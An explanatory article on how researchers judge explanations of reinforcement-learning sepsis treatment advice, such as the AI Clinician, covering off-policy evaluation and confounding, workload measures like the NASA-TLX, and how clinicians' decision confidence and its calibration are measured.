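# Judging AI explanations for clinicians by cognitive load and decision confidence: the case of reinforcement learning treatment advice

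## How reinforcement learning recommends treatment and what an explanation is meant to do

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a form of machine learning that finds which action in each situation leads to the highest total reward over time. It suits medical problems in which one decision changes the next, such as adjusting a drug dose over several days. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert et al., 2025) reviewed 46 studies of RL for tailoring treatment, most in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioral health. These RL systems give the clinician a recommendation and often an explanation of why the system made it. Researchers who test these explanations on clinicians commonly measure how much mental effort they take to use (cognitive load) and how sure clinicians then are of their own treatment decisions (decision confidence).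 Nearly all of that testing has used patients with sepsis.

### Fluids or vasopressors

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection inflames and injures its own organs. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) gave intensive care clinicians a set of cases that included a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator, with undiagnosed sepsis and low blood pressure. Her doctors can give her more intravenous fluid, so that her heart has more blood to pump, or a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine that tightens the blood vessels to raise the pressure. They can also give both. Fluid tends to help early on, but too much of it collects in the tissues and can harm the organs. A high dose of vasopressor can deprive the gut and fingers of blood.

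The clinician who treated this woman in real life gave more fluid and left the vasopressor unchanged. Most of the senior physicians who judged her case without AI help made the same choice. The RL system recommended the reverse: more vasopressor and no change in fluid. (The researchers had deliberately picked patients for whom the system departed from common practice.)

### The AI Clinician

That system was a rebuilt version of the AI Clinician, still the best-known model of its kind, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. Its developers trained it on about 17,000 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital.

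The model divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps. At each step it uses 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatments so far, to assign the patient to one of 750 states. The developers created these states by clustering, which groups records with similar measurements. An action is a combination of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours. Each has five levels (none, plus four ranges that each cover a quarter of the doses clinicians actually gave), which makes 25 possible actions.

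The reward comes only at the end and is +100 if the patient survives or −100 if the patient dies. The developers chose survival over a quicker measure, such as normal blood pressure, because treatments that improve the short-term numbers can make long-term survival worse, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) argued in reply to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

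From these pieces the model calculates a Q-value for each action in each state, which is its estimate of the future reward from taking that action. In symbols,

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

where the sum runs over every state s′ that might come next, T is the probability of reaching it (which the developers estimated by counting how often it happened in the records), R is any reward on arrival, and the last term is the Q-value of the best action from there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. At the AI Clinician's setting of 0.99, survival ten steps away is worth about 90 points instead of 100.

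Leaving the discount aside, if 78% of patients like the woman would survive after more vasopressor, that action has a Q-value of 78 − 22 = 56. If 75% would survive after more fluid, the Q-value is 50. The policy, the rule that the system has learned, is to recommend the action with the highest Q-value for the patient's current state.

Several of these design choices affect the advice a clinician sees. Clustering is the most troubling. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained a simplified sepsis policy with 100 clusters, then retrained it four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. The four-hour step is also a compromise, and Komorowski and colleagues concede that it is coarse. In *Exploring Time-Step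 Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun got the best and most stable results from steps of one and two hours, though only under one of the two training setups.

As a safeguard, the developers limited the AI Clinician to treatments that clinicians had used reasonably often. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action. In the remaining states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had chosen it.

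### Why there is no answer key

Developers of a program that looks for cancer in scans can check its output against a confirmed diagnosis, but nobody can check the advice on the woman's next dose this way. She received one treatment, and nobody can know what would have happened under the other. Whether she survives may not be clear until days later, after a dozen more decisions, and some patients die despite the best possible care.

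Komorowski and colleagues note that decades of research have not settled how much fluid an individual patient needs, which patients need vasopressors and when to start them, or how to balance the two, so experts disagree. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave complex cases to US critical care physicians. Working without AI, the physicians as a group chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case from the 14 to 16 available. The closest substitute for an answer key is a panel of experts who rate every option in advance, which gives a measure of decision quality that still rests on opinion.

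### Estimating the value of an untried policy

The developers of an RL system therefore have to estimate how well its policy would do from the records of patients whom clinicians treated by their own rules. This is off-policy evaluation. The AI Clinician's developers used a common method called weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have recommended. Each patient's weight is

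w = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy picks the action the patient received ÷ probability that clinicians pick it)

and the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the rewards, Σ(w × R) ÷ Σw.

Suppose ten patients are in the same state and each needs one decision. For patients in this state, clinicians give fluid 80% of the time and a vasopressor 20%. The new policy would give fluid 10% of the time and a vasopressor 90%.

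| Treatment received | Patients | Survived | Weight per patient | Total weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 8 | 6 | 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125 | 1 | 50 |
| Vasopressor | 2 | 2 | 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5 | 9 | 900 |

The estimate for the new policy is 950 ÷ 10 = 95. The clinicians' average is 60, since eight of the ten patients survived. The new policy looks far better, but two patients account for nine tenths of the evidence. Had one of them died, the estimate would have been 5 and the clinicians' average 40, and the new policy would have looked worse.

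Real records make this worse because the weights multiply across steps. If clinicians agree with the policy half the time at each step, only one patient in 8,192 will match it through 13 steps. When Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for the whole group. The AI Clinician's developers reduced the problem by assuming that their policy follows its own recommendation 99% of the time and does something else the other 1%. No weight is then exactly zero, but a single disagreement still cuts the top of the fraction from 0.99 to 0.01 or less.

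The method can also favor a policy for the wrong reason. In one of the comparisons by Gottesman and colleagues, the best policy appeared to be never giving any fluid or vasopressor. The only patients who match that policy are those whom clinicians left untreated because they were the least sick. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the AI Clinician's results, since a bias toward healthy patients would have led it to recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than clinicians give. That is a fair answer to the concern about healthy patients, but it does not address how few patients the estimate is based on.

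Converting the AI Clinician's headline figures to death rates gives a rough check on them. In a second database, covering 128 hospitals, its developers estimated the median value of the clinicians' policy at 56.9 and that of the AI policy at 84.5. Gottesman and colleagues approximate such values as γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m), where T is the number of steps in a typical stay and m is the mortality. With γ at 0.99 and stays of about 14 steps, 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% that the hospitals recorded, while 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. This estimate is crude because lengths of stay vary, but it is hard to believe that changing the doses of two treatments would reduce mortality that much.

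As further evidence, the developers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendation and rose as the two diverged. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment, and both produced much the same U-shaped curve. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, which alone can produce this pattern.

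Much of this is due to confounding, where something affects both the treatment and the outcome and so makes the treatment look better or worse than it is. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes it as the core problem of RL in acute care, because the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons that are only partly recorded. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) makes the same point about the MIMIC-III sepsis data, where clinicians probably acted on information missing from the database. In stroke care, *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) traces how severity of illness leaks into the reward itself and makes the learned policy look better than it is.

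The resulting advice can be dangerous. Gottesman and colleagues found that their own policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no data on what happens when doctors leave these patients untreated, so it scored that option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad outcomes.

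Later work has not removed these doubts. *Position* (2024), which reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, found that the ranking of RL algorithms shifted with the evaluation method and that random policies sometimes came out ahead. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a random policy's estimated value was negative under one method and positive under another. A model can also score well on average but poorly for some patients. The 2026 study by Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated a non-RL model with the same weighted importance sampling. The model's recommendations scored 2.97 points above clinicians' decisions overall, but 1.43 points below them among patients whose viable treatments varied widely. That deficit could be chance, but the difference between these patients and the rest was statistically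 significant.

One response is to test the policy directly. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) proposes changing a patient's physiological readings in a controlled way and checking whether the recommended doses follow the principles in treatment guidelines. The other response is to leave the final check to the clinician at the bedside, and explanations are meant to help with that check.

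### What clinicians see

The table gives a mock example of each main type of explanation for the 76-year-old woman. All the numbers are invented.

| Type of explanation | Mock example |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Blood pressure (very low) and lactate (high) did most to place this patient in her group. |
| Difference in Q-value | More vasopressor: 56. More fluid: 50. Difference: 6. |
| Predicted change in mortality | Risk of death 22% with more vasopressor, 25% with more fluid. |
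| Influential past patients | Of the most similar past patients, 50 received more vasopressor and 11 died; 40 received more fluid and 10 died. |
| Ranked alternatives | 1. More vasopressor (56; clinicians' choice in 30% of such cases). 2. More of both (54; 22%). 3. More fluid (50; 24%). |

Feature importance ranks the patient's measurements by how much they contributed to the model's output. The usual technique is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. Suppose a typical patient has a 10% chance of belonging to the woman's state. Her blood pressure alone raises the chance to 40%, her lactate alone raises it to 20%, and the two together raise it to 60%. Blood pressure adds 30 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted after lactate, so SHAP assigns it the average, 35. Lactate gets 15 by the same method, and together they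 account for the full 50-point rise.

What such a chart explains depends on what the researchers ran SHAP on. In their 2023 study, Sivaraman and colleagues applied it to the clustering. For each of the 750 states, they trained a separate classifier to predict whether a patient belonged there, and charted the five measurements that contributed most to the prediction. The chart showed clinicians why the model had grouped the woman with certain other patients, but not why more vasopressor would be good for that group, which is presumably what they wanted to know.

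The Q-value difference and the predicted mortality in the table are the same estimate in different units, since a gap of 6 on a scale from −100 to 100 equals three percentage points of survival. Predicted mortality is much easier to grasp, but it is also easier to mistake for an established fact about the treatment, even though it comes from the same confounded records as the Q-values.

Showing clinicians past patients lets them see how weak the evidence is. In the mock example, they can see that two more deaths in the vasopressor group would reverse the recommendation, which they could not tell from "22% against 25%" alone. Strictly, an influential patient is one whose removal from the data would change the output most. The model that Sivaraman and colleagues used in 2026 estimates mortality from a patient's nearest neighbors in the records, so its similar patients and influential patients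 are mostly the same people.

Ranked alternatives show how close the model's values for different treatments are, which a single recommendation would hide. While building their 2023 interface, Sivaraman and colleagues noticed that the AI Clinician often gives several actions nearly equal values, so they tested a bar chart of five options, colored by how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

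### Can an explanation expose bad advice?

Proponents of explanations argue that they give the clinician something to check. With the policies that advised minimal treatment for the sickest patients, a doctor who sees only "no fluid, no vasopressor" has to guess whether the system has detected something subtle or made a mistake. A display showing that almost no comparable patient went untreated would give the doctor a concrete reason to reject the advice. Gottesman and colleagues make a similar case for developers, who can treat a policy's dependence on clinically irrelevant measurements as a warning sign. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, add that developers can discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial.

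The best-known objection comes from Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi's group accepts that explanation techniques can help users understand a model in general but denies that they can justify a single decision. They argue that users often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, and fall back on unsupported intuition. Babic and colleagues go further. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they call what users gain from after-the-fact explanations "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognize, and warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause.

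Cinà and colleagues answer that the objection applies mainly to images. If a program highlights part of a scan, nobody knows whether it responded to the kidney the radiologist sees there or to something else. A blood glucose value means the same thing to everyone, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible basis for the output and weigh it against other test results.

This answer is only partly convincing for RL treatment advice. Sepsis models do use measurements with clear meanings, and a clinician can notice that the system has relied on a faulty blood pressure reading. But a clinician who has checked that the model describes the patient correctly still hasn't checked that its dose will help, because that depends on a forecast of everything that follows. Cinà and colleagues themselves say that explanation techniques do not generally provide evidence about the effects of treatment.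 Komorowski and colleagues concede that the feature importance they published for the AI Clinician does not make it interpretable for an individual patient.

Critics of explanations often recommend rigorous validation instead, arguing that if a trial shows a tool works, nobody needs to know why. Cinà and colleagues call this a false choice, since a tool can have both. A stronger objection in the case of RL for sepsis is that retrospective validation has proved unreliable. Until a trial shows that a policy helps patients, the clinician's ability to refuse bad advice is one of the few protections available, and only experiments on clinicians can show whether explanations strengthen that ability.

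### Safe adoption

Safe adoption here means that clinicians follow good advice and reject harmful advice, and that patients fare no worse than before. Concordance, the share of decisions that agree with the AI, cannot show that adoption is safe, because a clinician who follows every recommendation has perfect concordance but overrelies on the AI whenever its recommendation is wrong.

The definition is usable without an answer key because dangerous advice is easier to identify than the best advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested whether physicians would reject recommendations such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already raised blood pressure. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors who piloted six simulated sepsis cases agreed with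 the investigators' safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time.

Researchers propose judging explanations by cognitive load because a busy clinician may skip or misread one that takes too much effort, and questionnaires such as NASA-TLX can measure that effort quickly. They also propose decision confidence because a clinician who remains unsure may not act on good advice. However, confidence is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it is higher when the decision is right than when it is wrong.

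## How cognitive load is measured

John Sweller, an educational psychologist in Australia, developed the idea of cognitive load in the 1980s to explain how the way teachers present a problem affects what students learn from it. The idea is based on the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Working memory can handle only a few new items at once, and only briefly. These limits mostly don't apply to familiar material, because people recall it from long-term memory as a single item. *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design* (Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas, 2019) gives the example of the written word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in whole but someone still learning to read English has to piece together.

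Clinical expertise works in much the same way. An intensive care specialist recognizes low blood pressure, high lactate and a rising dose of norepinephrine as one familiar pattern, while a new trainee has to consider each separately and work out how they fit together. The same explanation can therefore take one clinician much more effort than another.

### Where the effort comes from

Sweller and colleagues originally described three types of load. Intrinsic load comes from the case itself and depends on how many facts the clinician has to consider together and how much they already know. For the 76-year-old woman with sepsis, the blood pressure, the fluid she has already received and the risk to her gut and fingers all affect one another, however they are displayed.

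Extraneous load comes from how information is presented. If the recommended dose is in one window and the similar past patients are in another, the clinician has to remember the dose while reading about the patients. Germane load is the effort that goes into understanding.

By 2019, Sweller and colleagues no longer counted germane load as a separate part of total cognitive load. They now treat it as the share of working memory that people devote to the problem rather than to its presentation. They made the change because many experiments had found that a clearer presentation reduced the total, which would have stayed the same if germane load had simply replaced extraneous load. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues, 2026), a review of 87 studies of software interfaces, also counts only intrinsic and extraneous load.

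A good explanation should lower extraneous load, for example by showing predicted mortality instead of Q-values. But it may rightly raise the effort that goes into understanding. A clinician who sees how few past patients support a recommendation has more to think about than one who sees only the recommendation. Sweller and colleagues argue that coping with uncertainty is part of a doctor's job, since doctors often have to decide quickly on incomplete information. The load it creates is therefore intrinsic, and they say training should prepare doctors for it instead of removing it. By the same reasoning, hiding the uncertainty in a recommendation to make it easier to read removes information the clinician needs.

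Experts may also need less explanation than novices. Educational researchers have repeatedly found that guidance that helps beginners becomes redundant as they learn, and can eventually make them perform worse. A chart showing an intensive care specialist that low blood pressure matters in sepsis may be an example. If so, a display that does well with medical students could do badly with senior physicians.

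These measures borrow from a theory of learning, but clinicians at the bedside are mostly making decisions. The larger practical problem is that most measures give a single total, which could rise because of a confusing layout or because of careful thought. Sweller and colleagues describe a ten-item questionnaire that separates intrinsic from extraneous load, with promising early results. Ayres, Lee and colleagues (2021) are less hopeful in *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load*. They think it debatable whether people can tell the types of load apart, and they know of no physiological measure that can.

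### The NASA-TLX

The most widely used workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), comes from a different tradition, the study of pilots and other operators. Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s. According to NASA's manual, the work took three years and more than 40 laboratory, simulator and in-flight experiments. The developers cut an earlier version from nine scales to six after finding that some were irrelevant (fatigue) or overlapped (stress and frustration).

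After a task, people rate it on each scale by marking a line with 20 intervals, which gives a score from 0 to 100. They then see the six scales in 15 pairs, such as effort and mental demand, and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times a person chooses it, from 0 to 5. The weights correct for differences in what people mean by "workload" and in what makes tasks demanding.

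The table shows invented ratings from a clinician who has just decided on a treatment at a computer.

| Scale | What the clinician rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | Own success (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
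| Effort | How hard they had to work | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | Stress, irritation, discouragement | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | 300 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 ÷ 15 = 64.7. Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives a "raw" score of 300 ÷ 6 = 50.

Much of the difference comes from physical demand. The clinician was sitting at a desk and never chose this scale as the more important of a pair, but it still counts for a sixth of the raw score. The other five ratings average 58. The rest of the difference arises because the clinician gave the most weight to mental demand, which also had the highest rating.

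The choice between raw and weighted scores can change the result when researchers compare explanations. Suppose a second display raises mental demand from 80 to 95 and lowers frustration from 40 to 25. The raw score stays at 50, so a researcher who used it would report no difference, but the weighted score rises from 64.7 to 68.7. For decisions made at a desk, the six separate ratings are more informative than either total. It also makes no sense to compare a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another, since the same ratings of the first display produce a raw score of 50 and a weighted score of 64.7.

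The main argument for the raw version is that it saves time. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that some researchers have found the weights redundant because the two scores correlate highly in some cases. But a high correlation across very different tasks is weaker evidence that the scores will agree on whether one chart is slightly harder to use than another. The time saved may also be small. According to NASA's manual, one set of weights can serve for many versions of the same task, so a clinician testing four explanations would make the 15 comparisons only once.

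Some researchers shorten the questionnaire much further. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a breast cancer experiment, used only two questions, on mental demand and stress, each with a five-point scale. Researchers often describe such measures as taken from the NASA-TLX, but the results are not NASA-TLX scores.

HRI Scale Database's expert-reviewed assessment, *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), notes that the original publication of the full questionnaire reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six scales belong together. Darejeh and colleagues cite a later Chinese study that fills part of this gap. Among 1,268 people in mentally demanding jobs, both reliability measures exceeded 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

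No score marks the point at which load becomes too high. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, which reviews a set of computer tasks resembling a pilot's, gives a rough guide. Across 19 articles, the average NASA-TLX score was 25.3 for easy versions and 62.8 for hard ones. But the ranges overlapped (10 to 56 for easy, 45 to 77 for hard), so the raw score of 50 in the example could belong to either.

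The performance scale causes a problem for research on AI advice because people rate how well they *think* they did, and a good rating lowers the workload score. Suppose the clinician in the example accepts a dangerous dose, feels sure it is right, and rates performance at 10 instead of 40. The weighted score falls from 64.7 to 60.7 and the raw score from 50 to 45. Part of the apparent drop in workload then comes from misplaced confidence. Researchers comparing load with confidence should check that their result does not depend on this scale.

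Another weakness is that clinicians fill in the questionnaire after the task and may have forgotten the difficult moments. NASA's manual suggests replaying a recording of the task and pausing it for ratings. In two simulations, one of a helicopter, ratings given this way correlated highly with ratings given during the task. This method would suit a simulated ward round, where stopping a physician mid-resuscitation to ask for ratings would spoil the exercise.

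### A single question

Fred Paas introduced a much shorter measure in 1992, in which people rate their mental effort from 1 ("very, very low") to 9 ("very, very high"). Clinicians can answer in seconds, even between patients, so it is the most practical of these measures on a ward. *Using a 360° Virtual Reality or 2D Video to Learn History Taking*, a trial with medical students, cites research on teaching in which the scale's reliability was 0.82 to 0.90.

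Sweller and colleagues report that the mental effort rating scale can detect small differences in effort, but they warn that researchers often alter it. Some ask how difficult the task was instead of how much effort people put in. Difficulty and effort usually rise together, but a clinician who gives up on a baffling chart could truthfully report high difficulty and low effort. Timing also matters. When researchers compared a single rating at the end of a session with the average of ratings after each task, the single rating was always higher. A study that collects ratings after every vignette will therefore tend to find lower load than one that collects a single rating at the end, even if the explanations are equally good.

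### Secondary tasks and decision time

One way to measure cognitive load without relying on self-reports is a secondary-task test, in which the person does something simple alongside the main task, such as tapping a foot in rhythm or clicking when a colored spot appears. When the main task takes up more working memory, less is left for the simple one, so the person taps more slowly or clicks later. Because the measurement is continuous, it can show which part of a screen increased the load.

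However, the secondary task adds load of its own and can disrupt the main one. Results also depend on which task people prioritize. When a case gets difficult, one doctor might stop tapping, while another might keep tapping and read less carefully. The method therefore belongs in a laboratory or simulator, because foot tapping could distract a physician who is choosing a real patient's vasopressor dose.

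Decision time is far easier to collect, since the software can record it without the clinician doing anything. Performance measures, including time and errors, were the most common type in the review by Darejeh and colleagues, appearing in 19% of studies, compared with 12% for the NASA-TLX. But a longer time can reflect a confusing display, a hard case, tiredness, inexperience, boredom or, on a ward, an interruption by a nurse.

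Longer decision time can also be a sign of appropriate caution. In the breast cancer experiment, Rezaeian and colleagues found that clinicians took longer and were less inclined to agree with the AI when it displayed low confidence in its answer. A researcher who treated all extra time as a drawback would have rated that display worse, even though the time came from clinicians thinking.

### Pupils, blinks and gaze

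Eye trackers use cameras to record pupil size, number of blinks and gaze direction. They do not interrupt the task, and some are portable, so researchers can use them in realistic settings, as they did in the simulated sepsis cases.

Pupils widen as mental effort increases, because the part of the nervous system that controls arousal also affects the pupil, but they also respond to light and emotion. If one explanation has a white background and another a dark one, pupil size will differ even if nobody reads either. Researchers can adjust for screen brightness in a laboratory, but this is much harder on a ward, where a doctor looks back and forth between a bright monitor and a dim bedside. Sweller and colleagues cite a study in which pupil size reflected load in young adults but not in old ones, which is a concern if the sample includes senior consultants.

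Blink rate is harder to interpret, and reviewers describe it differently. Darejeh and colleagues treat fewer blinks as a sign of higher load. Ayres and colleagues report that blinks generally become more frequent with workload, fatigue and time on a task, but less frequent when a task requires close visual attention. Reading is a visual task, so a demanding explanation should reduce blinking. At the end of a night shift, however, tiredness would increase it, and the two effects could cancel out.

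Gaze measures rely mainly on fixations, periods from about a fifth of a second to several seconds when the eyes stay still. Long fixations can mean that someone is processing a difficult item, but when people search a screen, high load tends to produce many short fixations. Researchers have to decide in advance which pattern they expect. Layout also affects the result, since a larger chart may attract more fixations without being harder to understand.

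Even so, gaze is the only one of these measures that provides evidence of whether the clinician looked at the explanation. It does not show whether the clinician understood or believed it.

Ayres and colleagues compared these methods across 33 experiments, along with measures based on the heart, lungs, skin and brain. Eye measures were the most sensitive physiological measures, but people's own ratings had the highest validity. This supports using questionnaires, perhaps with an eye tracker. It is weaker support for using either to judge explanations, because the review included only experiments that changed the difficulty of the task. It shows that these measures can distinguish a hard problem from an easy one, but not whether they can distinguish a good explanation of a problem from a bad one.

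### When low load is a bad sign

Judging explanations by cognitive load means treating those that take less effort as better. This is reasonable if clinicians do the same amount of checking with each explanation. But effort also falls when a clinician skips the explanation or decides to trust the system without checking further.

The following invented results are for two clinicians who each see ten recommendations, eight sound and two harmful.

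| | Checks each recommendation | Accepts every recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX score | 60 | 30 |
| Sound advice accepted | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Harmful advice rejected | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Good decisions overall | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

If the two clinicians had used different explanations, the second explanation would look much better on load alone, while the first would look only slightly better on overall decision quality because most of the advice was sound. Only the row for harmful advice shows the danger of accepting everything. If the researchers had included no harmful advice, the clinician who accepted everything would have had both lower load and better decisions. Researchers therefore need to report decision quality alongside load, with separate results for sound and harmful advice.

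Educational researchers have faced the same problem. Sweller and colleagues describe a measure called task involvement, which combines effort with performance. Low effort with poor performance indicates that the student was not engaged, so the low effort is not evidence of a good textbook.

Adding more measures of load does not help researchers tell a clear explanation from overreliance. Darejeh and colleagues judge a measure's validity partly by whether it agrees with others, such as whether NASA-TLX scores agree with time on task. But when a clinician stops checking the advice, the effort rating, the decision time and the time spent looking at the explanation will probably all fall together, so their agreement would not show that the explanation was clear.

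Asking clinicians whether they understood is not a reliable remedy either. Sweller and colleagues note that students who find a text easy to read tend to assume they have understood it and will do well on a test. Effort can also mislead students, some of whom conclude that they learned a lot because the work was hard. A better sign of understanding is whether the student can explain the solution to someone else. The equivalent for a clinician would be to explain why the system recommended more vasopressor for this patient and what finding would make that advice wrong.

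### Rating a text instead of a reader

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the term "cognitive load" differently in *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction*. Their system uses a language model to predict disease and write an explanation, but does not use RL to recommend treatment. They scored each explanation for cognitive load, which they defined as whether it is "easy for doctors to understand and analyze". Three doctors scored 100 explanations from each of five methods, and a language model, whose scores agreed with the doctors' 90% of the time, scored the rest.

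The scale runs from 1 to 10, and a *high* score means that the text is easy. The NASA-TLX and the Paas scale run the other way, so anyone who combined the results without noticing would reach the opposite conclusion. More importantly, the scores are opinions about a text, not measurements of the effort a doctor spent using an explanation to make a decision. A language model can predict the score a doctor would give, but it has no human working memory to overload and does not work under a doctor's time pressure.

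The results also show that ease of reading is a poor guide to whether a prediction is right. One test set came from cancer patients, some of whom had developed blood clots around a catheter. Doctors rated explanations from a general language model, Qwen3-235B, at 8.22 for ease and those from one version of the new system at 8.16. The general model's predictions were correct for 21% of patients and the new system's for 87%, but predicting "no clot" for everyone would have been right about 90% of the time, because only about one patient in ten had a clot. On a measure that allows for this imbalance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the general model scored 0.11 and the new system 0.14, too low for either to be relied on.

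In one example that Shao and colleagues published, the explanation concluded that a patient was at increased risk of a clot, but its final summary also listed several findings that pointed the other way. It received 7 for cognitive load, partly because this contrary evidence made it harder to follow. The researchers clearly valued opposing evidence, since they gave explanations credit for including it under a separate criterion. But a developer who optimized for low cognitive load alone would have a reason to delete those findings, even though a doctor would need them to notice that the prediction might be wrong.

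## How decision confidence is measured and when it is justified

If a display leaves out the findings that count against a prediction, a doctor will probably find the display easier to read and feel surer of the prediction. Researchers often treat greater confidence as a point in an explanation's favor, but whether it is depends on what the doctor has become more confident about and whether the doctor is right.

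### Four things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" to mean at least four different things. The table gives a sample question for each, with invented answers from a clinician who gives the 76-year-old woman more fluid although the AI recommended more vasopressor.

| Meaning | Sample question | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision confidence | How confident are you in your own treatment choice? | 6 out of 7 |
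| Trust in the AI | Do you agree that you are confident in the AI and that it works well? | 2 out of 5 |
| Felt effect of the AI | Did the AI make you less or more confident in your choice? | 3 out of 7 (slightly less) |
| Certainty the AI displays | How likely is this recommendation to be right? (The software answers.) | 80% |

Depending on the row, a researcher could report this one case as high confidence, low confidence or a small loss of confidence.

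Sivaraman and colleagues asked similar questions about decision confidence and felt effect in their 2023 study, and the answers to the two diverged. Clinicians rated the AI's effect on their confidence about one point higher (out of seven) when they saw a feature importance chart than when they saw the recommendation alone. Their confidence in the treatment itself did not differ significantly between displays, though with only 24 participants the study could have missed a modest rise. The paper's abstract describes the result as more confidence in the AI, and its introduction as more confidence in the clinicians' own decisions, but neither is quite what the clinicians rated.

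Asking clinicians how much the AI affected their confidence is the weakest of these measures because they have to guess how confident they would have been without it. Some may instead be reporting that they liked the chart.

The trust question comes from a scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The scale also covers whether the tool is predictable, reliable and fast. It is meant for people who have used the system a good deal, but a clinician in a half-hour experiment may have seen only three recommendations. A high score is also not always desirable. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reprints one item as "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A clinician who strongly agrees with that about a sepsis model has misunderstood the model, but the answer raises the trust score.

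The trust people report can also differ from how they act. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) cites some research in which the two matched closely and other research in which they differed so much that one team wrote of a "trust reliance paradox". *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses "trust" for what people report and "reliance" for how they act on the advice.

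The certainty that an AI displays is a property of the software. According to *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system*, prediction models typically give each possible answer a value between 0 and 1, which users take for the chance that it is right. The raw values are mostly unreliable, so the heart attack system's developers adjust them to match how often it is correct. RL advice has a further problem because a Q-value is not a certainty score. In the earlier example, a Q-value of 56 for more vasopressor meant an estimated 78% chance of survival, not a 78% chance that more vasopressor was the better treatment, though a hurried clinician could easily read it that way.

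### Calibration

Decision confidence is the most useful of these for judging an explanation, because researchers can compare it with the quality of the decision. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, use the example of a weather forecaster who predicts, on average, a 60% chance of rain in a place where it rains on 60% of days. A well-calibrated clinician would be right in about eight of every ten decisions made with 80% confidence.

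The simplest way to check whether confidence is justified is to subtract average accuracy from average confidence. The result, the over–under index, runs from −1 (complete underconfidence) to +1 (complete overconfidence). A more detailed method is to group decisions by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were correct. Ma and colleagues average these gaps, giving more weight to larger groups, to get the expected calibration error.

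Fleming and Lau point out that researchers can check a stated probability of 0.7 against events, but not a rating of 4. Sepsis researchers have mostly used ratings. A physician who circles 7 out of 10 may mean "fairly sure" rather than "right 70% of the time", so a researcher who wants to study calibration should ask for a percentage.

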